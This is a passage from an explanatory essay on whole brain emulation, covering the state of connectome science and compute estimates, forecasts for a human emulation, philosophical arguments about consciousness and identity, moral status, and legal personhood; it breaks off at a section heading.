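# Governing whole brain emulations: control, trust, personhood and late regulation

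## What a brain emulation is and how close the science has come

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of one human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, though Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap in 2008. The field that has developed since then is small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Many of them want a brain they can experiment on without the limits of living tissue. Clinicians would like to test treatments on an emulation, and some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a machine with a human architecture would be easier to align with human values.

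If such a program ever ran, it would have a person's memories and character, and someone else might own the hardware it ran on. People disagree about whether it would be conscious, but the engineering does not depend on the answer. The biological person who was scanned is the original. Emulations that descend from the same scan are copies, and whoever controls the hardware is the operator. Writers who regard an emulation as the continuation of the original call it an upload. Fidelity is how closely, and for how long, an emulation matches the original in behaviour, memory, learning and character.

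Zanichelli and colleagues, following the 2008 roadmap, separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces its target's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a chatbot trained on a person's diary, which picks up the writer's style and opinions and can be convincing on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the chatbot will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

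A medical "digital twin" also differs from an emulation in that it stays linked to a living patient, while an emulation needs no such link once the scan is complete. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, which covers a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, a twin represents one specific person and changes as new measurements of that person's brain arrive. Its builders would combine detailed microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and MRI of the whole brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) describes a plan to train a brain model on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and notes open questions about its utility and feasibility.

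A partial emulation is a working model of some brain functions that falls short of a whole person. Neuron count alone does not determine whether an emulation is whole. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the target's neurons, but Maximilian Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), also requires a wiring diagram, some of the non-neuronal cells and hormone-like systems that modulate neurons, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. Schons, who led the 2025 report project, knows of no model of any animal that has all of these.

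### Scanning, rules, running

Making an emulation requires scanning a particular brain, working out the rules by which neurons respond and change, and running the result on a computer.

Scanning a brain in enough detail to map its connections currently destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopes reveal the shape of cells but little of their chemistry, so the map lacks much of what determines the strength of a connection. A newer method, expansion microscopy, also destroys the brain. It swells the tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections, and dyes can then mark particular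 proteins. Scanners that work on living people are far too coarse to show single connections.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent projects on small animals. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that scanning a whole human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with much faster optics might reduce that to 16,000 microscope-years and perhaps $4 billion, though those optics do not yet reach the necessary resolution. These are rough calculations by one author, who worked with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and describes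 the appendices, which hold much of the arithmetic, as mostly Claude-written.

Even a perfect scan would capture the brain at only one moment. To simulate its activity, researchers also need to know how each type of neuron reacts to its inputs over several timescales. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, and biophysicists have known the equations governing these responses for decades. Connections between neurons strengthen or weaken briefly over seconds, and more durably over minutes and hours. The brain also grows new connections and prunes old ones over days and weeks. Biologists understand the slower processes much less well than the fast ones.

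Most brain models so far simulate fast responses but hold the long-term strength of every connection constant. Such a model cannot learn, because lasting memories depend on lasting changes in the connections. An experience sets off a burst of activity that dies away and leaves the connections as they were. According to the LessWrong post, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but no longer. It could recall the original person's childhood but would have no way to retain a conversation from that morning.

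Making an emulation's connections change as a living brain's do is difficult because nobody can observe those changes in enough detail. High-resolution imaging kills the tissue, so it captures each brain at only one moment and cannot show how the same connection differs hours later. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and chemically preserve them at set times. The post estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion, but its author does not know how many would be needed.

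Small errors in the rules might matter a good deal. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a single genetic variant can measurably affect cognitive style. The author infers by analogy that an emulation with faulty rules would resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but changed in mood, learning and personality. Nobody has an emulation to test this on. If the inference is right, an hour's conversation would be a poor test of fidelity, because the errors would build up later.

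The third step is computing. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion connections, and a detailed model updates them 10,000 times per second. Updating all of them every time takes around 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, nearly all for the connections. But a cortical neuron fires only one to five times a second, so almost every update changes nothing. A program that updates a connection only when a signal reaches it avoids most of the work. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must hold the state of every connection, some 3 to 5 petabytes, ready for use.

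The post estimates from this that a single emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Holding three petabytes in memory would alone take about 37,500 such chips, so most of the range depends on compressing the data further. The post's central figure of $40,000 for an hour of running assumes 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each.

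The same calculation limits speed. All the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next, and with 20,000 chips the neuron calculations take about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, the whole step has to fit into 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, it has to fit into 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron calculations. The estimated ceiling is therefore about five times human speed. The estimated cost of an hour's thought is $8,000 to $40,000, compared with $200 for a senior professional.

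Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips for a human-scale run, with much simpler neurons, but both authors draw on the 2025 report, so the agreement is weak confirmation. A larger problem is that the estimate uses the hardware of the 2020s, whereas Schons puts a first human emulation, on optimistic assumptions, in the late 2040s. Chips will presumably improve, and engineers might find ways to compress an emulation into something cheaper, which the LessWrong author takes seriously but could not quantify. The figures are best read as a reason to doubt that the first emulations would be cheap or numerous, and are of little use for predicting cost or numbers a century later.

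### What a mind in software could do

An emulation would consist of data and a program, and whoever held both could do things with it that nobody can do with a person. The operator could copy it without another scan, though the second copy would need hardware to run on. The two copies would start with identical memories and diverge as their experiences differed. The operator could also slow the emulation down, run it faster than a human thinks if the hardware allowed, or pause it for a year without it noticing.

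An emulation could be saved like any other file. If the running version failed on Friday, the operator could restart it from a state stored on Monday. The operator could also use that stored state to reset a working emulation, removing everything it had learned, decided or suffered since Monday. The feasibility of editing is harder to judge. Changing the strength of a connection or the level of a simulated hormone would be computationally trivial, but to remove one belief and leave the rest alone, an editor would have to know how the brain stores beliefs, which a connectome does not show. Deletion would require no such knowledge, and the emulation could not be restarted once the operator had erased every stored state.

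These abilities come from being software, so they would apply to both crude and high-fidelity emulations. An emulation with access to its own files could use some of them on itself.

### Worms, flies, mice

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but there is still no faithful emulation of it. According to the LessWrong post, the most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic locomotion with fixed connections, but does not learn or represent any individual worm. Schons attributes this to a shortage of recordings. The best experiments record about half the neurons for a few minutes in immobilised worms. They record under a third when the worm moves freely, because its body bends faster than current software can track. The lack of a faithful emulation after four decades with a complete map is strong evidence that wiring alone is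 not enough.

The fruit fly has supplied the field's best results. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed the connectome of an adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model with very simple neurons. When they fed artificial sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced the circuits for feeding and grooming. It did not fly, court or learn, and most of the virtual brain was inactive in the feeding test.

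In March 2026, the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, beside an image of a fly brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon's team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and converts their activity into commands to walk, turn, groom or feed. Controllers in the body model carry out the movement, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

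The team says that learning, hunger and hormonal changes are largely missing, and that its engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect things like turning speed. The team also calls the visual system's activity in the video "decorative" because it barely influences behaviour.

Critics think these concessions leave the claim with little content. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that in a real fly some 15,000 neurons outside the brain coordinate the legs, and Eon's model contains none of them. The body controllers already produce walking, so replacing the connectome with a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would make the video look much the same. Andregg answers that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies, rightly it seems, that by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in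 2024, so the word "upload" no longer marks an achievement.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the worm's connectome to the body of a virtual fly. They connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate artificial network, by trial and reward, to turn the worm's motor activity into leg movements that matched those of real flies. The virtual fly walked convincingly. Worms have no legs, so the walking could not have come from the worm's wiring, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. The editors of the journal eLife judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

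The parallel with Eon's fly is inexact, because Eon used the right animal's brain and trained no network to translate between brain and body. But in both cases the realistic gait came from a component that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, so the gait is not evidence that the brain model is accurate. Carboncopies, a non-profit concerned with emulation, concludes that a test has to compare the activity of the model's circuits with known biological patterns.

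Nobody has a complete connectome of any mammal, even a mouse. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of those 120,000. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a much larger simulation of the mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Its builders used reference databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't reproduce any individual mouse's brain.

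Human-scale simulations show the same imbalance more sharply. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. A German team has since shown that a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons, could run on the supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes the Sussex physicist Thomas Nowotny, who objects that matching the brain's size is not enough to simulate the brain. Reaching that size is now a problem of money and engineering, but researchers still lack data about what real neurons do.

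### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. The rest of his forecast depends on that success. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could be ten times as high, the mouse could take ten more years, and the human could take 20 to 50 more. His forecast for the first human emulation therefore ranges from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

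The forecast is also for something less than an emulation of a person. Schons expects the first models to be generic, without any individual's memories or personality, because builders will have to pool data from many brains. He gives no date for a faithful copy of a particular individual. The LessWrong author suspects that even the generic model's connections would be fixed, although Schons says a viable model must include changing connections.

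The two also weigh AI differently. Schons doubts that it will shorten the schedule much, because chemistry limits how fast tissue can be fixed, cut and stained, and each of the dozens of steps involved can fail. The LessWrong author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. On that view, human emulation comes after AGI, but perhaps not long after. Working out the neuronal rules might take 3 to 12 months, testing on a mouse 2 to 4 months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain another 2 to 4 months.

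The author considers six months in total very optimistic and thinks the work could easily take more than a year. Even the slower timeline would give governments little time to react. The six-month estimate assumes about $10 billion of equipment, simulations that replace most laboratory experiments, and success at every step on the first attempt. Such success would be unusual, especially since the field has not yet emulated a worm.

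## Whether an emulation would be a person

Even if a human emulation behaves exactly as its original would, no test of behaviour can establish whether it is conscious (has subjective experience), is the same person as the original, or has moral status (its interests count for its own sake). For human beings, the answers to these three questions go together. A neighbour who wakes on Tuesday is conscious, is the same woman who went to bed on Monday, and has interests that others ought to respect. For an emulation, the answers could differ. It might feel pain without being the person whose brain was scanned, or it might repeat all of that person's opinions and feel nothing.

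Philosophers usually use "person" to mean a being with memories, plans and an awareness of itself as lasting through time. Legal personhood is a separate status that legislatures and courts confer.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Most arguments that an emulation would be conscious rest on functionalism. Functionalism holds that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role (what causes it and what it leads to), whether or not it occurs in neurons. For example, the belief that it is raining comes from looking out of the window and leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella.

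Experience is a harder case, since seeing green does not seem to be only a matter of causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers has the best-known argument that functionalism also holds for experience, whose felt qualities are called "qualia". In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagined surgeons replacing a brain bit by bit, and he applied the case to emulations in *Mind Uploading* (2014). The argument has seven steps.

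1. A computer can reproduce the input and output of every part of the brain that affects what the brain does.
2. Surgeons could therefore replace the neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, and the person's behaviour would never change.
3. Along the way, consciousness would vanish at a single step, fade gradually or stay.
4. It would not vanish at a single step.
5. It would not fade.
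6. So it would stay, even after the last neuron had gone.
7. What is true of the replaced brain is true of anything organised in the same way, including a program started from a scan.

Chalmers defends step 4 by dividing the replacement into smaller parts. If consciousness vanished when the surgeons replaced one region, they could instead replace that region in ten smaller pieces. Consciousness would then either fade across the ten replacements or vanish with one of them, and that piece could be divided again. If consciousness never faded gradually, a whole mental life would eventually have to depend on a single neuron, or something smaller, which he finds extremely unlikely.

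For step 5, Chalmers asks what fading would be like. Mogensen (2024) retells the case in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Dave is watching a basketball game, with glaring uniforms and a roaring crowd. Joe is Dave with about half his neurons replaced. If Joe's experience had faded, he would see pale pink and murky brown and hear a distant rumble. But his parts all do what Dave's do, so he would still praise the bright colours and believe what he said. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational being with nothing wrong in its workings could be so mistaken about its own experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects that a being so mistaken does have something wrong with it, and that Chalmers excludes this only by assuming that all faults are functional. The objection has force, because step 5 depends on how well people know their own experience, and no outsider could check Joe's.

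Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion covers only perfect duplicates, and early emulations would probably be imperfect. A stroke can alter a person's experience without ending it. Similarly, moderate errors in an emulation would not necessarily prevent consciousness, but they could make its experience different and perhaps worse.

### Silicon, water pipes and living cells

John Searle denied that running a program could ever be enough for a mind. In 1980 he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. To answer the objection that a program might copy a real brain, he imagined the man operating water pipes and valves arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. The man turns the valves according to his instructions and the right answers come out, but Searle thought that nothing there understands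 Chinese. Functionalists answer that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is of a brain, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not.

Searle mainly objects to step 7, the move from a replaced brain to a program. He held that brains produce consciousness through their physical powers, much as stomachs digest, and that a set of rules for manipulating symbols has no such powers, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers agrees about storms but points out that a simulated computer is a computer, so a simulation can share some properties with what it simulates. The replacement argument is meant to show that consciousness is one of those properties. Searle also doubted step 5. In 1992 he imagined a patient who feels his sight going as chips replace his brain, and who hears his own voice report, against his will, that he sees a red object.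 But the patient's alarm would have to occur somewhere in his brain, and every part of his brain is doing what it did before.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, is also incompatible with step 7, but for a different reason. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that the whole constrains its own past and future states more than its parts do separately. This measure, written Φ, depends on the physical components, not the program they run. In an ordinary processor each component affects only a few others at a time, so Tononi and his supporters expect a very low Φ whatever the software. They could accept chips in the skull that connect to one another as the neurons did, but would object if a distant computer did the processing over a radio link, a variant that Chalmers treats as equivalent.

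If they are right, the same emulation could be conscious on one machine and not on another. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes a related distinction between a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, and a duplicate, which is subject to the same relevant causal processes, as some brain-inspired "neuromorphic" hardware might be. One objection to integrated information theory is that it allows two machines to give identical answers forever when only one of them is conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also pointed out that simple grids of logic gates, which do nothing intelligent, can have a higher Φ than a human brain.

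Others tie consciousness to life, though they do not all deny the same premise. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects steps 1 and 2. Neurons burn fuel and maintain themselves as well as passing signals, and he doubts that any silicon part could do all of that. Mogensen cites Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith for the similar view that the laws of nature may sharply limit which materials can have a brain's organisation. These objections count more against silicon implants than against emulations, because a program only has to calculate how burning sugar affects a neuron's firing, and biologists know of nothing in principle that prevents this. To exclude emulations, someone who ties consciousness to life has to add that metabolism matters to experience directly and not only through its effects on firing, which amounts to denying step 5 or step 7.

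Block takes roughly that position. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2022) describes Block's biological theory, on which consciousness arises from the interaction between electrical and chemical signals in nervous tissue. Part of the evidence is an old vision experiment in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. If a cue afterwards picks out one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but could report only a few. If so, one leading functionalist theory is wrong to hold that being conscious consists in being available for report. Other researchers interpret the results differently. Even if Block is right about report, functionalists can look for a different functional role, so the experiment gives only indirect support for the biological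 theory.

Eric Mandelbaum does not endorse the biological theory, but he argues that a wiring diagram leaves out too much. Serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other chemicals can change what a neuron does or silence a whole circuit, and in the worm *C. elegans* they can affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. On his argument, either the biological theory is true and no program will be conscious, or functionalism is true at some level below the neuron and an emulation has to copy far more detail than its supporters hoped. The 2025 report on the field and Maximilian Schons in effect accept the second option, since Schons's list of requirements includes hormone-like systems. On their view, Mandelbaum's argument makes emulation harder but doesn't rule it out. Mandelbaum thinks the project would be hopeless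 for a long time if it required detail down to individual molecules.

He also argues that an emulation without feelings would be useless as well as unconscious. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a mind that felt nothing would want nothing. It would not act, and it might not even have beliefs, because beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action. This is a good argument against a bare wiring diagram, but it proves less about a true emulation, which by definition behaves as the original would. If the emulation gets up early to finish its work, something in it serves as motivation, and either that something involves feeling or action does not require feeling.

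Mandelbaum is less worried by the view that thinking depends on having a body. Anyone able to copy a brain could also supply simulated senses, limbs and objects to handle, which would be easier.

Mogensen disputes step 3, the claim that consciousness must vanish, fade or stay. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only *brain* activity counts, just as only H₂O is water. As silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing having it is a brain, because "brain" is a vague word, like "heap", and no single neuron marks the boundary. In the middle of the series, there would be no fact about whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and he would definitely have no other experience. He never sees pale pink, so he isn't mistaken about what he experiences, yet consciousness is gone by the end.

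The reply works only if there can be borderline cases of being conscious at all. Chalmers and Searle both reject this idea, and many people find it hard to make sense of. The reply also requires experience to be spread across the brain in the right way, which Mogensen regards as the weakest point. He claims only that the argument for consciousness in silicon is weaker than it looked, which seems fair. The gradual replacement case is still the best reason to expect a high-fidelity emulation to be conscious, but it falls well short of proof.

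### One original, several successors

Even if an emulation were conscious, it might not be the same person as the original, because two things can be exactly alike and still be distinct. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin lived on.

The simplest case is destructive scanning. A laboratory slices and images Dave's brain, destroying it, and starts one emulation, DigiDave. DigiDave remembers Dave's childhood. On psychological theories of identity, a person lasts as long as the right chain of memories, intentions and character does, so Dave has probably survived. On biological theories, a person lasts as long as the brain or the living body does, so Dave has died.

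Suppose a future scanner copies Dave's brain without damaging it. BioDave walks out of the laboratory, and an emulation, DigiDave, starts up on a computer. Almost everyone would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. Chalmers builds an argument from this case that a destructive scan would kill Dave. The argument is that DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, so he is not Dave when the scan destroys it either, since the program and its history are the same.

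One possible answer is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave did not exist. But this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Whether the same program is Dave or a copy of him would depend on whether a technician remembered to destroy the brain.

Even that solution fails when the laboratory destroys Dave's brain and starts two emulations. Both remember being Dave and neither is closer to him, so there is no reason to choose one over the other. But they cannot both be Dave. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so if both were Dave, they would be one person. Yet one may be reading while the other sleeps.

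In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit drew the radical conclusion that everything worth caring about can remain even when identity does not. He discussed teletransporters and divided brains rather than emulations, but the cases are similar. If only one of the two emulations had been started, we would have been ready to say that Dave survived. Starting the second takes nothing away from the first, so it can hardly be as bad for Dave as death. Parfit argued that what matters is relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Connections are direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity is an overlapping chain of them. Dave stands in relation R to both emulations, though he is identical to neither.

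Parfit's view is useful for imperfect emulations because relation R, unlike identity, comes in degrees. An emulation that fails on Friday and is restarted from Monday's stored state loses four days of connections, about as much as a patient with a short spell of amnesia. An emulation that could form no lasting memories would keep its connections to Dave's past but form almost no new ones. Mandelbaum asks whether you could be yourself as "a sickly sloth" if you are now full of energy. Parfit could answer that the fewer connections remained, the greater the loss would be, without having to say at what point you would cease to exist.

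Parfit thought, about a similar case, that dying while one's replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. This view is hardest to accept when the scan is non-destructive. Suppose BioDave, the original, learns an hour after the scan that he has a few days to live. Few people in his position would feel that they had little to lose. Chalmers adds the practical difficulty that if Dave survives as both the original and the emulation, it is unclear why only one of them should have his rights.

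Chalmers also has an argument on the other side. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any single month kills him, so the wholly artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. The surgeons could do the same over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and an instant replacement is the limit of that series. If Dave survives the slow versions, it seems he should survive the instant one too. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the stages in between preserve Dave's identity, just as a ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, while a replica built from scratch is a different ship. He leans towards the optimistic view, but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan and would choose gradual replacement if he could.

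### What philosophers answered

In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In 2020 it repeated that question and added one about uploading, whose wording is in its *Survey questions*. The percentages count those who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

| Year | Question | Survival | Death | Other |
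|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death? | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 2020 | Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death? | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| 2020 | Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death? | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The first two rows do not show a trend, because the surveys used different methods. The later one reached many more departments. It also excluded people who skipped the question from its percentages, while the earlier one counted them under "other". The two rows from 2020 are easier to compare, although about 1,580 people answered the teletransporter question and only about 1,020 answered the uploading one. Much of the extra pessimism about uploading may be because the teletransporter rebuilds a living brain and an emulation does not.

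The uploading question also combines two issues, whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. A philosopher who thinks that no program is conscious would answer "death", and so would one who thinks that the emulation would be conscious but someone else. The word "replaced" also leaves open whether the change is gradual or sudden, which Chalmers thinks matters a great deal. So the 54 per cent who answered "death" were not necessarily rejecting conscious emulations. The nearest evidence on that subject comes from a question about which kinds of being are conscious, in which 39 per cent accepted that some future AI systems would be and 27 per cent rejected it. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness in 2020, with 33 per cent. In the same survey, 67 per cent said that Searle's Chinese room does not understand.

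In 2009 the answers closely followed philosophers' theories of identity. Chalmers reports that 67 per cent of those with a psychological view chose survival and 22 per cent chose death. Among those with a biological view, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent chose death.

The split matters less to how emulations should be treated than it may seem, because someone who votes "death" may still believe that DigiDave is conscious, has friends, dreads deletion and wants to finish a book. These traits make him a person, if anything does. Whether he is Dave depends on his relation to someone in the past, but his interests can count without that relation, just as a newborn baby's count although she continues nobody's life. Being a copy may be a good reason to refuse DigiDave the house, but it is no reason to think that hurting him would be acceptable.

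### From virtual mice to virtual people

How much a being's interests count depends on more than whether it is conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. For a utilitarian the relevant property would be the capacity for pleasure and pain, and for a Kantian it would be the capacity to reason. On the Kantian view, an emulation that reasoned as Dave does might have a claim to respect even if it felt nothing. But most of the debate concerns suffering, which nobody knows how to detect in software.

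Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a rule for acting without that knowledge, the principle of analogy. As he explained to Gizmodo, it may be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as the system it copies, and researchers should treat it accordingly. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one. He does not claim that the emulated mouse feels anything. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as expecting no agreement on whether software can suffer, and recommending virtual painkillers or emulations with no pain system.

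For animals the rule is modest, because an emulation gets only the protection the real animal has. A fruit fly emulation would get almost none, since laboratories may do nearly anything to fruit flies. The ordinary rules on anaesthesia and unnecessary pain would apply to a mouse emulation, and a simulated anaesthetic would be easy to provide.

The same principle is far more restrictive when applied to human beings. Nobody may experiment on a person without consent, even painlessly, and nobody may own a person. An operator who followed the principle strictly would need DigiDave's consent for almost everything, which would defeat the purpose of some of the medical research people want emulations for. If DigiDave is conscious, this is no reason to reject the principle, since medical research on unwilling people is wrong however useful it is.

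A human emulation, unlike a mouse, could also describe its feelings. Its reports would be weak evidence, because a perfect duplicate would say the same things whether or not it felt anything. They would still be better evidence than a chatbot's, because a chatbot that claims to be sad may be imitating sentences people have written, whereas the emulation's claim would come from a working copy of the process that leads the original person to say so. Anyone who trusts the original's reports needs a reason, such as Searle's or Tononi's, to dismiss the copy's.

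The analogy is less reliable for damaged emulations and for events that never happen to human beings. A defective emulation may have a mental life quite unlike its original's, so a healthy person is the wrong model for it. The Gizmodo article carries a warning that the first conscious machines might experience their own defects and would have no political lobby. A partial emulation with a pain system and no means of complaint would deserve more care than its poor performance suggests. A summary of Sandberg's paper *Can software suffer?* (2014) lists some questions that have no close human parallel, such as when it is right to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what happens if someone deletes one version and leaves others running. Human ethics has no ready rule for a reversible death. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise warn that applying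 human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. The principle is a good guide to what an emulation might feel, but not to what follows from pausing or copying it, which depends on what control over such a mind involves.

### What caution costs

Rough numbers can illustrate the case for precaution. Let *p* be the probability that an emulation can suffer, *H* the harm of mistreating it if it can, and *C* the cost of protecting it, whether or not it can suffer. Protection is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the cost is a tenth of the harm, a probability above 10 per cent is enough. Someone persuaded by Mogensen's reply to lower their confidence from 80 per cent to 40 would still have reason to protect the emulation. The harm could also be very large, because an operator could run a mistreated mind for years, or run many of them. The people best placed to judge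 whether an emulation can suffer would often profit from deciding that it cannot.

However, *C* is sometimes very large. At the first section's estimate of $40,000 an hour, a duty to keep every emulation running would cost about $350 million a year for each one. If an emulation felt nothing, that money would benefit nobody, when it could have paid for a great deal of medicine. Refusing painful experiments on emulations may also lead to more experiments on living animals, which almost certainly do suffer. And if emulations cannot feel, giving them property or voting rights would take wealth or political power from people and give it to unfeeling machines, or to whoever runs them.

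These objections count against only some protections. Virtual painkillers require few resources, and storing a paused emulation instead of deleting it requires few compared with running it. Both measures seem justified even if the emulation is fairly unlikely to be conscious. Protections that require more resources, such as a right to run continuously, need better evidence, both about consciousness in general and about the fidelity of the particular emulation.

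Caution can also support different assumptions about the same emulation. An operator deciding how to treat DigiDave, an emulation of Dave, is safer assuming that he is conscious. But when Dave decides whether to let a laboratory slice his brain to make the emulation, it is safer for him to assume that it will not be conscious, or that it will be someone else. If a society treated emulations as people out of prudence, Dave might think it was settled that he would survive the procedure, and he could die as a result.

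## Legal standing, and how to count copies

A legal person is an entity that can hold legal rights and duties, and it need not have moral status. A company, for example, can own property, sue and owe tax, but it cannot suffer and has no moral status of its own. A chimpanzee can suffer, and cruelty laws give it some protection, but American courts have consistently refused to treat animals as legal persons. Similarly, a court might deny legal standing to a conscious emulation, or a legislature might give it to one that feels nothing.

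Lawyers disagree about what makes something a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories. Under the orthodox theory, which the jurist John Chipman Gray set out in 1909, a legal person is anything that has a legal right or duty. Companies, cities and ships qualify, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person. Inner life is irrelevant under this theory, so a legislature could make DigiDave, the emulation of Dave, a legal person without waiting for philosophers to agree about consciousness.

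The legal scholar Visa Kurki objects that the orthodox theory fits badly with babies and animals. Some theorists hold that rights protect people's choices. Babies cannot yet make such choices, so they would have no rights, but they are legal persons. If rights instead protect interests, as other theorists hold, cruelty laws already give animals rights, though courts do not regard animals as persons. Kurki proposes that personhood is a bundle of separate items. Some are protections, such as safety from violence and from being owned. Others are powers and burdens, such as making contracts or answering for a crime.

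A baby has most of the protections and almost none of the burdens. Enslaved people in the United States had the burdens without the protections. In 1859, for example, Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that an enslaved woman named Amy was a "person" who could be prosecuted under a law against stealing mail, although she was also property. The bundle theory is the more useful one for emulations because it lets a legislature grant some protections and burdens without the others. A legislature could protect DigiDave from deletion without letting him vote. It could also hold him criminally liable while treating him as property.

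### Death, inheritance and crime

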